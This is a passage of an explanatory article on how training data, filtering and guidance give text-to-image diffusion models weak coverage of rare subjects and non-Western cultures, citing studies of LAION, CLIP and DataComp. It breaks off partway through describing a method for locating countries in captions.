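# Long-tail and cultural bias in text-to-image diffusion models

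## How a text-to-image diffusion model learns from captioned images

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. It learns to do this from captioned images, usually hundreds of millions or billions of them, which developers collect from the web. These models draw common things convincingly but often fail on things that few web pages show. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 was asked for a "jebena, from Ethiopia", a clay coffee pot, it produced pictures that did not resemble pottery. The same system drew "ceramic diyas", small Indian oil lamps, accurately every time.

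Both objects are small and made of clay, so the difficulty of drawing them hardly explains the gap. Rege and colleagues attribute such errors to too few examples of the rarer thing in the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that explanation directly because the company has not released DALL-E 3's training data, but the explanation fits the way these models learn.

### Training on noisy pictures

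Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training procedure on which later image generators built. One round of it goes like this:

1. Draw an image $x_0$ at random from the dataset.
2. Draw a timestep $t$, a whole number from 1 to $T$. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$.
3. Draw noise $\epsilon$, which is one random number from a standard normal distribution for each value in the image.
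4. Multiply the image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and the noise by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, then add the two results to get a noisy image, $x_t$.
5. Run the network on $x_t$ and $t$ to predict $\epsilon$, then adjust its weights slightly so that the squared error of the prediction shrinks.

The value of $\bar\alpha_t$ determines how much of the original image remains at step $t$. It is the product of the factors $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$ for all steps $s$ up to $t$, where $\beta_s$, the small amount of noise added at step $s$, rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. The original image's weight, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, is about 0.28 at step 500 and only about 0.006 at step 1000. The network only has to remove fine grain when $t$ is small, but a caption helps most when $t$ is large, because the network then has to infer the layout and subject from almost nothing.

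Ho and colleagues trained without captions. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained with them, using the design behind Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models. To save computation they first compressed each image into a smaller grid of numbers and ran the whole noising procedure on that grid. Their training loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

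$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where

- $x$ is an image and $y$ its caption, which together make one training pair;
- $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the compressed image, and $z_t$ is that compressed image after the addition of noise for timestep $t$;
- $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, drawn from the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$;
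- $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder, the network that turns a caption or prompt into numbers;
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoising network, whose output is its prediction of $\epsilon$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights;
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of squared differences, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of training pair, noise and timestep.

Because the loss is an average over training pairs, each pair counts the same, whatever it shows. A subject with a million pairs contributes a thousand times as many terms to the loss as a subject with a thousand pairs. The formula doesn't correct for this imbalance. Developers can correct for it by changing which pairs they sample, though minimizing the loss doesn't require them to.

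### The text encoder and CLIP

The encoded caption steers the denoising network through cross-attention. The text encoder produces a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or word fragment. At several layers, the network compares each location in the noisy picture with each of those vectors, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add a mix of text information to that location. The operation is written $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where the queries $Q$ come from the picture, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. A word can influence the picture only through the vectors that the encoder assigns to it.

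Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network. Many other systems, including the first versions of Stable Diffusion, reuse the text half of CLIP, a model OpenAI built to match images with captions. CLIP's training set held 400 million image–caption pairs, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. In each training step, the two encoders process a batch of 32,768 pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between each image and its own caption, and lowers it for the more than one billion wrong pairings in the batch.

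To make those 400 million pairs more balanced, the developers searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The cap limits the most common subjects but cannot add examples of rare ones. The query list also leans towards English. It starts from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, to which the developers added common word pairs, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles and the entries of WordNet, an English lexical database. An object that English speakers seldom write about could easily have no query of its own, and would then enter the data only if its caption matched another query.

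Dataset builders also use CLIP to filter web images, and researchers use it to score generated images. A gap in what CLIP learned can therefore affect a model's training data, the encoding of the prompt and the scores its images receive.

### From random noise to a picture

To make a new picture, the system draws pure random noise $z_T$ and works backwards from $t=T$ to $t=1$. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the sampler removes part of it. In Ho and colleagues' version, carried over to the compressed image, the update is

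$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \sigma_t\,\eta$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $\eta$ is a small dose of fresh noise (zero at the last step) and $\sigma_t$ is its size. A decoder then expands the result into full-size pixels. Later samplers take larger strides and often need only a few dozen steps.

A random number generator produces the starting noise, and the random seed is the number that initializes the generator. Repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same picture, but changing the seed changes the picture. A prompt therefore corresponds to a distribution of possible pictures, and a single image reveals little about that distribution. Rege and colleagues illustrate this by asking how many of 100 samples for the prompt "an image of a house" show Japanese or Canadian houses.

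### Guidance

Samples made by the plain procedure tend to follow the prompt loosely. The usual fix is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replaced the label of an image with a blank at random, in 10, 20 or 50 percent of cases, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without a description. (Rates of 10 and 20 percent worked about equally well, and 50 percent did worse.) During generation the network runs twice per step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in the notation common for text prompts, written here for the compressed image:

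$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t\,|\,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t\,|\,y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t\,|\,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ is an empty caption and $s$ is the guidance scale. The update above then uses $\tilde\epsilon$ in place of $\hat\epsilon$. At $s=1$ the empty-caption terms cancel, so there is no guidance. Ho and Salimans write the same formula using a guidance strength $w = s-1$.

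If the network's predictions were exact, guidance would amount to favouring images in proportion to

$$p(x\,|\,y)\left[\frac{p(x\,|\,y)}{p(x)}\right]^{w}$$

The ratio in brackets is large for images that are much more likely given the prompt than in general. Guidance therefore pushes sampling towards the clearest examples of whatever the prompt names and away from atypical ones. Ho and Salimans note that real networks follow this only approximately.

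Stronger guidance makes the generated pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans tested this on small ImageNet pictures (64 by 64 pixels, labelled by category). When they raised $s$ from 1 to 5, the Inception Score, which is high mainly when a classifier recognises the pictures with confidence, rose from 54 to 260. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the generated set lies from real photographs, worsened from 1.8 to 26.2. A little guidance ($s=1.1$) improved both. Some of the later worsening may come from the oversaturated colours that strong guidance produces, but the samples also grew visibly more alike. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still describes the method as trading diversity for a closer match to the guiding information.

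Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of diversity could do harm where "certain parts of the data are underrepresented". Their experiments used category labels, so they did not test this for cultures or countries. Still, the formula gives some reason to worry about prompts that name a country, because the images that most clearly signal that country are likely to be the familiar ones.

### Concepts, the head and the long tail

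A concept here is anything a prompt can name and a picture can show, such as an object, species, person, style or festival. Its concept frequency is the number of training pairs in which it appears. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted this in three ways for 4,029 concepts. They searched the captions for each concept's name, ran an automatic tagging model over the images, and counted the pairs in which both methods found the concept. The counts differ because web captions often leave out things a picture shows or mention things it doesn't.

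In every dataset they examined, a few concepts appeared extremely often and more than two thirds appeared at almost negligible rates. The common concepts are the head of the distribution and the rare ones are its long tail, with no agreed cut-off between them. The 4,029 concepts came from existing test sets for image models, so somebody had already thought them worth testing. The full tail, which includes every regional dish and household tool in the world, is probably much longer.

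Rege and colleagues also use "head" and "long tail" to describe a generator's own behaviour, because they cannot see the data behind most systems. They compared images generated from a dish's name alone with images generated from the word for its category, "dumpling". Polish pierogi scored 0.83 for similarity and Ghanaian banku scored 0.49, so they infer that pierogi are in the head and banku is in the tail. This evidence is indirect, because a low score may also reflect a real difference between the dish and a generic dumpling. Here, "head" and "long tail" refer to training data unless otherwise noted.

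Rarity also comes in two forms. A rare subject is a real thing with few training images, such as a jebena, a type of coffee pot. A rare combination is an unusual pairing of familiar parts, such as a raccoon with horns. Some papers call both "rare concepts", but for the combination a model can use what it learned from many images of raccoons and horns, whereas it has few images of jebenas to learn from.

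### Three kinds of failure

An uneven dataset can show up in the finished picture in three ways.

- A named subject comes out wrong. In Udandarao and colleagues' tests of Stable Diffusion models from 2022 and 2023, prompts for a chuck-will's-widow, a North American nightjar, could produce a different bird, and prompts for an ocarina, a small wind instrument, could produce something that was no ocarina at all. One picture and a reference photograph are enough to reveal the error.
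- An open detail gets the same answer every time. "A photo of a house" is an underspecified prompt, because it leaves the country, the climate and the building material open. The picture must settle them anyway, and whatever the model tends to choose is its default. Each picture may be a perfectly good house. The fault appears only across many seeds.
- A named culture shrinks to a stereotype. The prompt does specify the country, and the model answers with a narrow set of well-known associations, often outdated or demeaning ones: a person from that country always in traditional dress, for example. Such a picture can be accurate in every detail and still belong to a set that misrepresents the place.

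Researchers need different tests for these failures, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, stronger guidance may make a weakly learned subject easier to recognise but also make the default houses more alike.

### Commercial systems that go beyond diffusion

The account so far fits Stable Diffusion well, but it fits the large commercial systems of 2026 less closely, and developers publish little about how those systems work.

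In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4o rewrote the user's prompt in more detail before DALL-E 3 received it, according to Interconnects. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with image generation inside GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025). The company described DALL-E as a diffusion model and the new generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before. OpenAI declined to say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, uses diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), which also gave 12 May 2026 as the retirement date for DALL-E 3. Images 2.0 has an optional "thinking" mode that adds reasoning and live web search before generating the image, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), for the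 September release, lists public internet data, partners' data and material from users and staff as sources but does not describe the architecture.

Google's Nano Banana image models build on its Gemini language models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro as the base, and The Decoder reports that the system, unlike standard diffusion models, runs a reasoning step before it renders anything. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Flash as the base. Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026) reports that the newest version, Nano Banana 2.1, began to power the Google Pics app in November 2026.

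With systems like these, a wrong jebena could come from the image data, a language model's misinterpretation of the prompt, or a poor search result. An outside tester sees only the prompt and the picture, so a test of the whole system cannot by itself show what the diffusion model learned from its captions.

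## How web collection and filtering favour common subjects

Developers build most large image–text datasets by scanning public web pages and then filtering the results automatically. LAION-5B is an open dataset that supplied training images for Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that a single filter removed about 90 percent of some 50 billion candidate pairs. A photograph of a jebena, a clay coffee pot, on an Ethiopian café's website could be dropped at half a dozen points in this process, and at several of them it is probably more likely to be dropped than a photograph of a coffee mug in an American online shop.

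### From the camera to the web archive

Web collection depends on who takes pictures and puts them online, but there is little evidence about who these people are. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) examined a test set with 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions and judged that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western ones. Twelve of the 100 pictures from the Arab world showed cars. A country can therefore appear in a dataset even if its residents did not choose what to show.

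A few commercial platforms also supply many of the images. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million LAION-5B pairs from Pinterest, 140 million from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and 72 million from the presentation-sharing site SlidePlayer.

LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, found these images through Common Crawl, an archive that has scanned the public web since 2008. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion each month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses it as the best available stand-in for the crawlable web but describes its coverage as incomplete and uneven.

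The gaps are easiest to see in language coverage. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) found 160 languages in Common Crawl, 100 of which have many speakers and support from institutions such as schools. Among languages with many speakers and stable everyday use but no such support, only about 3 percent appeared. If people write about an object mainly in one of the missing languages, later filtering cannot recover those pages.

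### Alt text

The LAION pipeline takes its captions from alt text, the description attached to an image in a page's code, and skips any image without one. In a survey of a million home pages, the accessibility group WebAIM (2019) found that 33.6 percent of 36.7 million images had no alt text. Of the alt text that existed, 16.8 percent was repetitive or useless, such as a file name or the word "image". Buschek and Thorp put the share of images with alt text much lower, at under 40 percent for the web as a whole. The two counts may differ because popular home pages get more care than the average page, and because WebAIM did not treat deliberately empty alt text as missing.

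People who write alt text often write it for search engines. Shopify sellers want their products to rank well, and SlidePlayer seems to fill in the field automatically with words from the slides. One caption that Buschek and Thorp reproduce reads "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". Sellers have a financial reason to name a product precisely that a family posting festival pictures does not, so this step probably favours things sold online.

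LAION then dropped every pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. The text minimum would exclude an image captioned only "pho" but not one captioned "banku".

### The English-language filter

Software then sorted LAION-5B's captions by language. It labelled 2.32 billion pairs as English and 2.26 billion as one of more than 100 other languages, and it could not place the remaining 1.27 billion. The sorting was rough. Buschek and Thorp found 34 million captions labelled as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, but most of the ones they looked at were in English or another language.

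Sorting the data by language keeps all of it, but training on the English part alone, as Stable Diffusion's developers largely did, leaves out the rest. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced the places mentioned in captions for everyday things such as houses and flags. South American countries accounted for 26.4 percent of the places in Spanish captions but only 1.8 percent in English ones.

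To test the effect on what a model learns, Pouget and colleagues trained SigLIP models, close relatives of CLIP, on three versions of WebLI, Google's private web dataset. The first version had only the English pairs, the second had pairs in all languages, and the third had all the pairs with non-English captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version, and each model processed 10 billion pairs. The table compares the English-only models with those trained on translated global data.

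| Test | What the model must do | English only | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | name household items from 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Google Landmarks | name landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| GeoDE | name common objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL | name concepts chosen by speakers of five non-Western languages | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | name objects in mostly Western photographs | 70.4% | 68.2% |
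| COCO | find the right image for a caption, mostly Western | 42.9% | 37.8% |

Training on translated global data instead of English-only data improves accuracy slightly for household objects and more for landmarks. An English-only model mislabelled the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households was 32.5 points with English-only training and 27.4 points with translated global data. The biggest improvement was in identifying the country a picture came from. A simple classifier trained on the model's learned features, with 25 pictures per country, rose in accuracy on GeoDE from 23.2 to 36.5 percent with translated global data.

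ImageNet and COCO are the tests that developers most often report, and models trained on English-filtered data score higher on both. A team that chose its data by those scores would keep the filter without noticing its drawbacks. Pouget and colleagues partly solved this problem by training on global data first and finishing with a short run on English image-text pairs. This kept ImageNet accuracy level and raised landmark accuracy from 44 to over 45.5 percent.

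These models recognise images, and the study didn't train any image generators that reuse the models. The English data was a subset of the global data, so the English-only models probably saw fewer distinct images, which may explain part of their deficit.

### The CLIP similarity threshold

Because so much alt text is useless, dataset builders check whether it fits the picture. They pass the image $x$ and the caption $y$ through CLIP and keep the pair only if

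$$\cos\big(f(x),\,g(y)\big) \ge \tau$$

where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text encoders and $\tau$ is a cut-off. For an earlier dataset, *LAION-400M* (2021), the builders set $\tau$ at 0.3 after looking at examples. For LAION-5B they used 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. Small changes matter a great deal here: by Buschek and Thorp's count, raising the cut-offs by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pairs, or 16 percent of the dataset. They also found that the very highest scores mostly went to pictures containing printed text that matched the caption.

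A low CLIP score can mean that the caption is wrong or that CLIP hasn't learned the word. If CLIP's training data contained few jebenas (Ethiopian coffee pots), a correctly captioned photo of one may score no better than a mislabelled photo of a teapot, and the filter would discard both.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured which image-text pairs a filter excludes. They applied the standard CLIP filter from DataComp, an academic benchmark for comparing data filters, to 12.8 million raw pairs and kept the best-scoring 30 percent. In a random sample, 35.5 percent of captions were in English, and 48 percent of those passed. These figures imply that only about 20 percent of the other captions passed, and that English's share grew to roughly 57 percent. Languages that were already scarce tended to have the lowest pass rates, a pattern that Hong and colleagues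 call exclusion amplification.

Among country domains with at least 10,000 pairs, those with the highest pass rates were mainly Western and those with the lowest were mainly non-Western. Stock-photo sites had a higher pass rate than any other category of website. The sample contained 42 percent more single-face images labelled male than female before filtering and 64 percent more afterwards. Race fitted this pattern less closely. From lowest to highest pass rate, the groups assigned by the researchers' method were Asian, White, Latino and Black.

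The audit used software to guess people's gender and race, and web addresses to guess location. It also can't separate CLIP's preferences from real differences in caption quality. When Hong and colleagues looked at English captions alone, the gap between Western and non-Western sources shrank and persisted in only some comparisons, so language accounts for much of it. The language penalty may have been milder in LAION-5B than in DataComp, because LAION-5B's builders scored non-English captions with a multilingual version of CLIP.

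A controlled experiment suggests that CLIP filtering harms a model's cultural coverage even when all the training data is in English. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on 5 billion English image-text pairs that had passed a CLIP filter with one trained on 5 billion English pairs drawn at random. The model trained on filtered data did better on Western-oriented tests but worse on tests of cultural diversity. A filter that the researchers had trained on multilingual web data also hurt diversity, so replacing CLIP with a less English-centred filter may not be enough.

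### Unsafe images, duplicates and dead links

LAION's builders mostly tagged sexual and offensive images and left users to remove them. Investigators later found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. DataComp's builders instead ran safety classifiers before releasing their pool. Such classifiers could remove some groups more than others, and Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate-speech detectors flagged text by African Americans more often. Their audit began after the safety step, so it doesn't measure what that step removed.

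Duplicates give some images extra weight. LAION-400M's builders removed repeats by comparing web addresses and alt text, which misses copies of a picture that many sites host at different addresses. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, about 12 percent of the total. Widely copied pictures are likely to show famous things, so thorough deduplication would probably cut common subjects more than rare ones.

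LAION also distributes links to images, not the images themselves. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues report in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) that they could still download 90.7 percent of the dataset's images in September 2022. Anyone who collects the images later will probably get fewer. Losing a tenth of the images matters less for a subject that has a million than for one that has twenty.

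### The aesthetic score

Developers who want attractive output often filter the data further. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's vector for an image and predicts how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select subsets of its English data. About 1.2 billion images score at least 4.5, 600 million score at least 5, and about 625,000 score at least 6.5. Stability AI used LAION-Aesthetics data for the first versions of Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney fine-tuned on the subset scoring at least 5.

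Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced whose preferences the predictor was trained on. About 60 percent of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34 percent were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87 percent of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. LAION's founder built the predictor alone and chose between versions partly by his own "subjective taste".

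The researchers then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. Nearly all of these were paintings, prints or photographs, and most were by Western or Japanese artists. In the European Paintings department, 483 of 2,289 images scored 6 or higher, compared with none of the 6,191 images of art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

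Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a Western bias, but the medium probably matters as much as the culture. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score, 4.29, and only 12 of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6. In small random samples from three collections, every image scoring 6.5 or above showed a landscape, a city or a person, while half of those below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. A plain photograph of a clay coffee pot would probably score badly wherever the pot came from. The effect on rare subjects may still be serious, because so many of them are dishes, tools and vessels.

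The 6.5 cut is also far stricter than the cut of 5 that produced the 600-million-image subset. The median scores imply that a cut of 5 would keep more than half of the European paintings but remove more than half of the African, ancient American and Oceanian art. However, Taylor and colleagues found that images whose captions mention Asian or African people were more likely to reach 6.5 than images whose captions mention Europeans. They caution that captions seldom describe somebody as white or European, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

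### Whether more data helps

If filters favour common subjects, one remedy is to filter less and collect more. Wang and colleagues tried this at the largest scale yet reported for image–text data. They gathered 100 billion pairs from the web, removing only harmful images and personal information, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained SigLIP models on each set for the same total of 100 billion examples, so training on the 1-billion-pair subset repeated each pair about 100 times.

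Random sampling keeps the proportions the same. At every dataset size, 35 percent of the data is labelled English and 0.036 percent Telugu. The number of examples does grow, so a subject with 20 image-text pairs in the smallest set should have about 2,000 in the largest.

Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on Western-oriented tests ($p = 0.9$). For the largest model, the ImageNet error rate fell from 25.6 to 24.9 percent. Results on tests of cultural diversity improved significantly ($p = 0.002$), but unevenly. The error rate for identifying the country in a Dollar Street photograph, after ten examples per country, fell from 59.1 to 53.7 percent, while the error rate for naming the household objects in such photographs fell only from 48.6 to 47.4 percent. Languages with little data gained more than languages with a lot.

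Rare subjects benefit from having more examples even when their share of the data stays the same, but more data does not seem to reduce stereotypes. Given a random image and a choice between the labels "male" and "female", the models picked "male" about 85 percent of the time at every scale, and their associations between gender and occupation did not weaken either. Girrbach and colleagues cite two audits that found more bias with LAION's 2-billion-pair dataset than with its 400-million-pair one.

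Wang and colleagues report that the larger dataset also narrowed differences between groups, but the income gap on Dollar Street hardly changed. It fell from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model and widened slightly for the middle one. The models recognise images, as in Pouget and colleagues' study, and the experiment did not include an image generator trained on 100 billion pairs. Besides collecting more of everything, developers can deliberately raise the share of scarce data.

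### Synthetic captions

Since about 2023, developers have been able to replace poor alt text with new captions written by a vision-language model. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 largely on long captions of this kind. They are clearly more useful than a caption like "IMG_2041", and a generator that learns from detailed descriptions should follow detailed prompts better. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* extends this approach by giving 19 million Re-LAION images captions with a fixed structure.

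A common worry is that the new captions replace specific names with generic ones. A captioning model that works from pixels alone can use a name only if it recognises the thing or can read the name in the picture. If the café's alt text was "jebena" and the model writes "a black clay pot on a tray", the new caption is longer, fluent and correct, but it loses the only word that linked the picture to its subject. An accuracy check would not catch this. Captioning models also learn from uneven data, so they are most likely to miss names that are already scarce.

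Captions that Girrbach and colleagues generated for people in LAION-400M show that this doesn't always happen. One caption describes a speaker at a podium in "traditional Middle Eastern attire", then names a thobe (a long robe) and an agal (the cord that holds a headscarf in place). It also includes "Dubai World Cup", copied from the podium, but not the speaker's name. One published example can't show how often captions include such details, and the researchers wanted descriptions for an audit, not for training a generator. Still, the example fits the mechanism, because the caption included terms the model had learned or text it could read, but not a name that the picture didn't show. The claim is plausible for rare subjects but too sweeping as a general rule.

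Developers who replace alt text with generated captions can still preserve the subject's name by keeping the alt text for some training steps or giving it to the captioning model as a hint. Non-English captions can also be translated. In Pouget and colleagues' experiment, machine translation worked better than discarding the non-English pairs on all four tests of cultural diversity.

### What developers do not disclose

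Outsiders know this much about LAION and DataComp because their builders published the data and the code. Stability AI named LAION as the source for its early models, but the model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, mentions only "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", as Taylor and colleagues point out. Readers can't tell from this whether "synthetic" refers to captions, images or both, or what the filters removed. Taylor and colleagues suggest that lawsuits and public criticism of LAION may have made developers more cautious.

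Google has not released WebLI or the 100-billion-pair set, citing standard industry policy on proprietary data. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists data sources in broad terms but omits the language mix, the similarity cut-off, whether an aesthetic score was used and the share of machine-written captions. Without those details, outsiders can't tell at which step a rare subject dropped out of the data.

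## How unevenly training datasets cover subjects and countries

Researchers can download the open datasets and count what they contain. A minority of subjects and about 15 countries account for most of the material, and they are largely the same in every dataset. These counts are less exact than they look because nearly all of them depend on what people wrote in captions.

### Counting 4,029 concepts

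Udandarao and colleagues compiled their list of concepts from 27 test sets for image models: 17 for classifying pictures, two for matching pictures with captions and eight for generating pictures. The classification tests supplied the names of categories, such as fish ("tench"), activities ("brushing teeth") and places ("abbey"). They took the nouns from the other tests, so the caption "A man is wearing a hat" supplied "man" and "hat". They dropped any concept with fewer than five test examples.

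They then searched five datasets for each concept. CC-3M and CC-12M are Google collections of web images with alt text, and YFCC-15M comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The other two are LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics. The search had three steps:

1. **Caption index.** Software picked out the nouns in every caption, reduced them to their dictionary form (so that "dogs" counts as "dog") and stored a list of the captions containing each word. For a concept of several words, the researchers kept the captions that appeared on every word's list.
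2. **Image tagger.** A tagging model called RAM++ produced, for each picture, a probability that each concept was visible. To help with unfamiliar names, the researchers gave it a short description of every concept, written by GPT-4. They counted a concept as present at a probability of 0.7, because cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 let in too many wrong pictures.
3. **Intersection.** The final frequency is the number of pairs in which both searches found the concept.

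The last step counts a photograph only if its caption mentions the object and the tagger recognises it. This excludes a photograph of a ladle captioned "Sunday lunch", and also one captioned "ladle" if the tagger fails to recognise the object. Taggers also learn from uneven data, so this one probably misses rare things more often than common ones, which would make rare things seem even rarer in the dataset than they are.

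Some of the zero counts in the data look like misses of this kind. CLIP models trained on LAION-400M recognised concepts with a count of zero about as accurately as concepts with a count between 1 and 10 (47 against 46 percent for one model, 60 against 59 percent for a larger one). A model trained on CC-3M, which is more than a hundred times smaller, scored 5 percent on zero-count concepts and 14 percent on those with a count between 1 and 10, so more of the zero counts for CC-3M are probably correct.

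### The head and the tail

Over two thirds of the concepts charted from the classification tests are almost absent from every dataset. The chart omits concepts with a count of zero, so the full tail is even longer.

To build a test of rare subjects, Udandarao and colleagues picked 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M. Their median count was 97.5 image-text pairs, out of about 400 million in the dataset. Many of the 290 are birds, snakes and aircraft models that few people could name. The list also includes eggnog, the ladle and the letter opener, which are familiar in English-speaking countries but seldom the named subject of a picture.

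*Nightshade* (2023), a computer-security paper, reports how often each English noun appears in the captions of a 600-million-pair version of LAION-Aesthetics. More than 92 percent of the nouns each appeared in under 0.04 percent of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000. "Night" appeared in 0.22 percent (about 1.3 million pairs), "dog" in about 0.1 percent (600,000) and "alien" in 0.0087 percent (52,000). Even very common words appear in a tiny share of the data, but the differences between words are large. "Alien", which people often type into Midjourney, is far from the bottom of the list.

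The same subjects tend to be common or rare across web datasets. Udandarao and colleagues compared the concept frequencies of four datasets and found correlations from 0.63 (CC-3M with LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M with YFCC-15M), even though the datasets were built quite differently. For example, CC-3M's builders removed proper names, while LAION's kept raw alt text. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the web itself is long-tailed and that any dataset drawn from it will be too. The same tagger labelled all four datasets, so its errors may have raised the correlations somewhat, and LAION-400M had the lowest correlations with the others, at 0.63 to 0.76. Still, a developer who adds a second web dataset to fill gaps in the first will probably get mostly more of the same subjects.

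### Captions that don't match their pictures

The two searches also show how often a caption does not match its image. Udandarao and colleagues called a pair misaligned if no concept appeared in both the caption and the image. They then checked 200 random pairs from each of four datasets by hand, marking a pair as misaligned if its caption was irrelevant to the image.

| Dataset | Pairs sharing no concept | Misaligned in hand check |
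|---|---|---|
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | not checked |
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |

YFCC-15M does worst because Flickr users tend to write about the occasion instead of describing the picture, and its builders did not filter for text quality. LAION-400M probably does best because its builders had already used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly.

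Captions can leave out important things even when this figure is low, because a pair passes if the picture and caption share a single concept. If a picture shows a woman pouring coffee from a jebena, the caption "woman with coffee" passes but doesn't help the model learn what a jebena is. For a given rare subject, the share of pictures whose captions fail to name it could be far higher than 5 percent.

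Some researchers count only captions and assume that they miss few images. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) tested this assumption for ten celebrities by running face recognition on 100,000 random images from LAION's English data. For each celebrity, images that matched the face but lacked the name in the caption made up at most 0.051 percent of the sample, and the paper concludes that counting captions is reasonable. But that percentage is a share of all 100,000 images, most of which do not show the celebrity. The software found Abraham Lincoln in 52 images, and only one of their captions named him. Some of the matches may be wrong, and Lincoln may be a special case because his portrait is on American coins and banknotes. Even so, the test gives little reason to trust caption counts for objects, which people probably name less reliably than they name celebrities.

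*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that LAION-400M captions generally mention objects, colours and food more often than mental states, moral judgements or stereotypes. The paper cautions that caption counts can't show whether a subject is rare in the pictures or people just don't mention it.

### From a caption to a country

Counting countries is harder than counting objects because captions often name a town and leave out the country. "Cambridge" could be in England or Massachusetts, and "Buffalo" could be a city or an animal. Basu and colleagues handled this with a method they call extract, retrieve and predict:

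1. **Extract.** Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash picks out the main place named in the caption, or reports that there is none.
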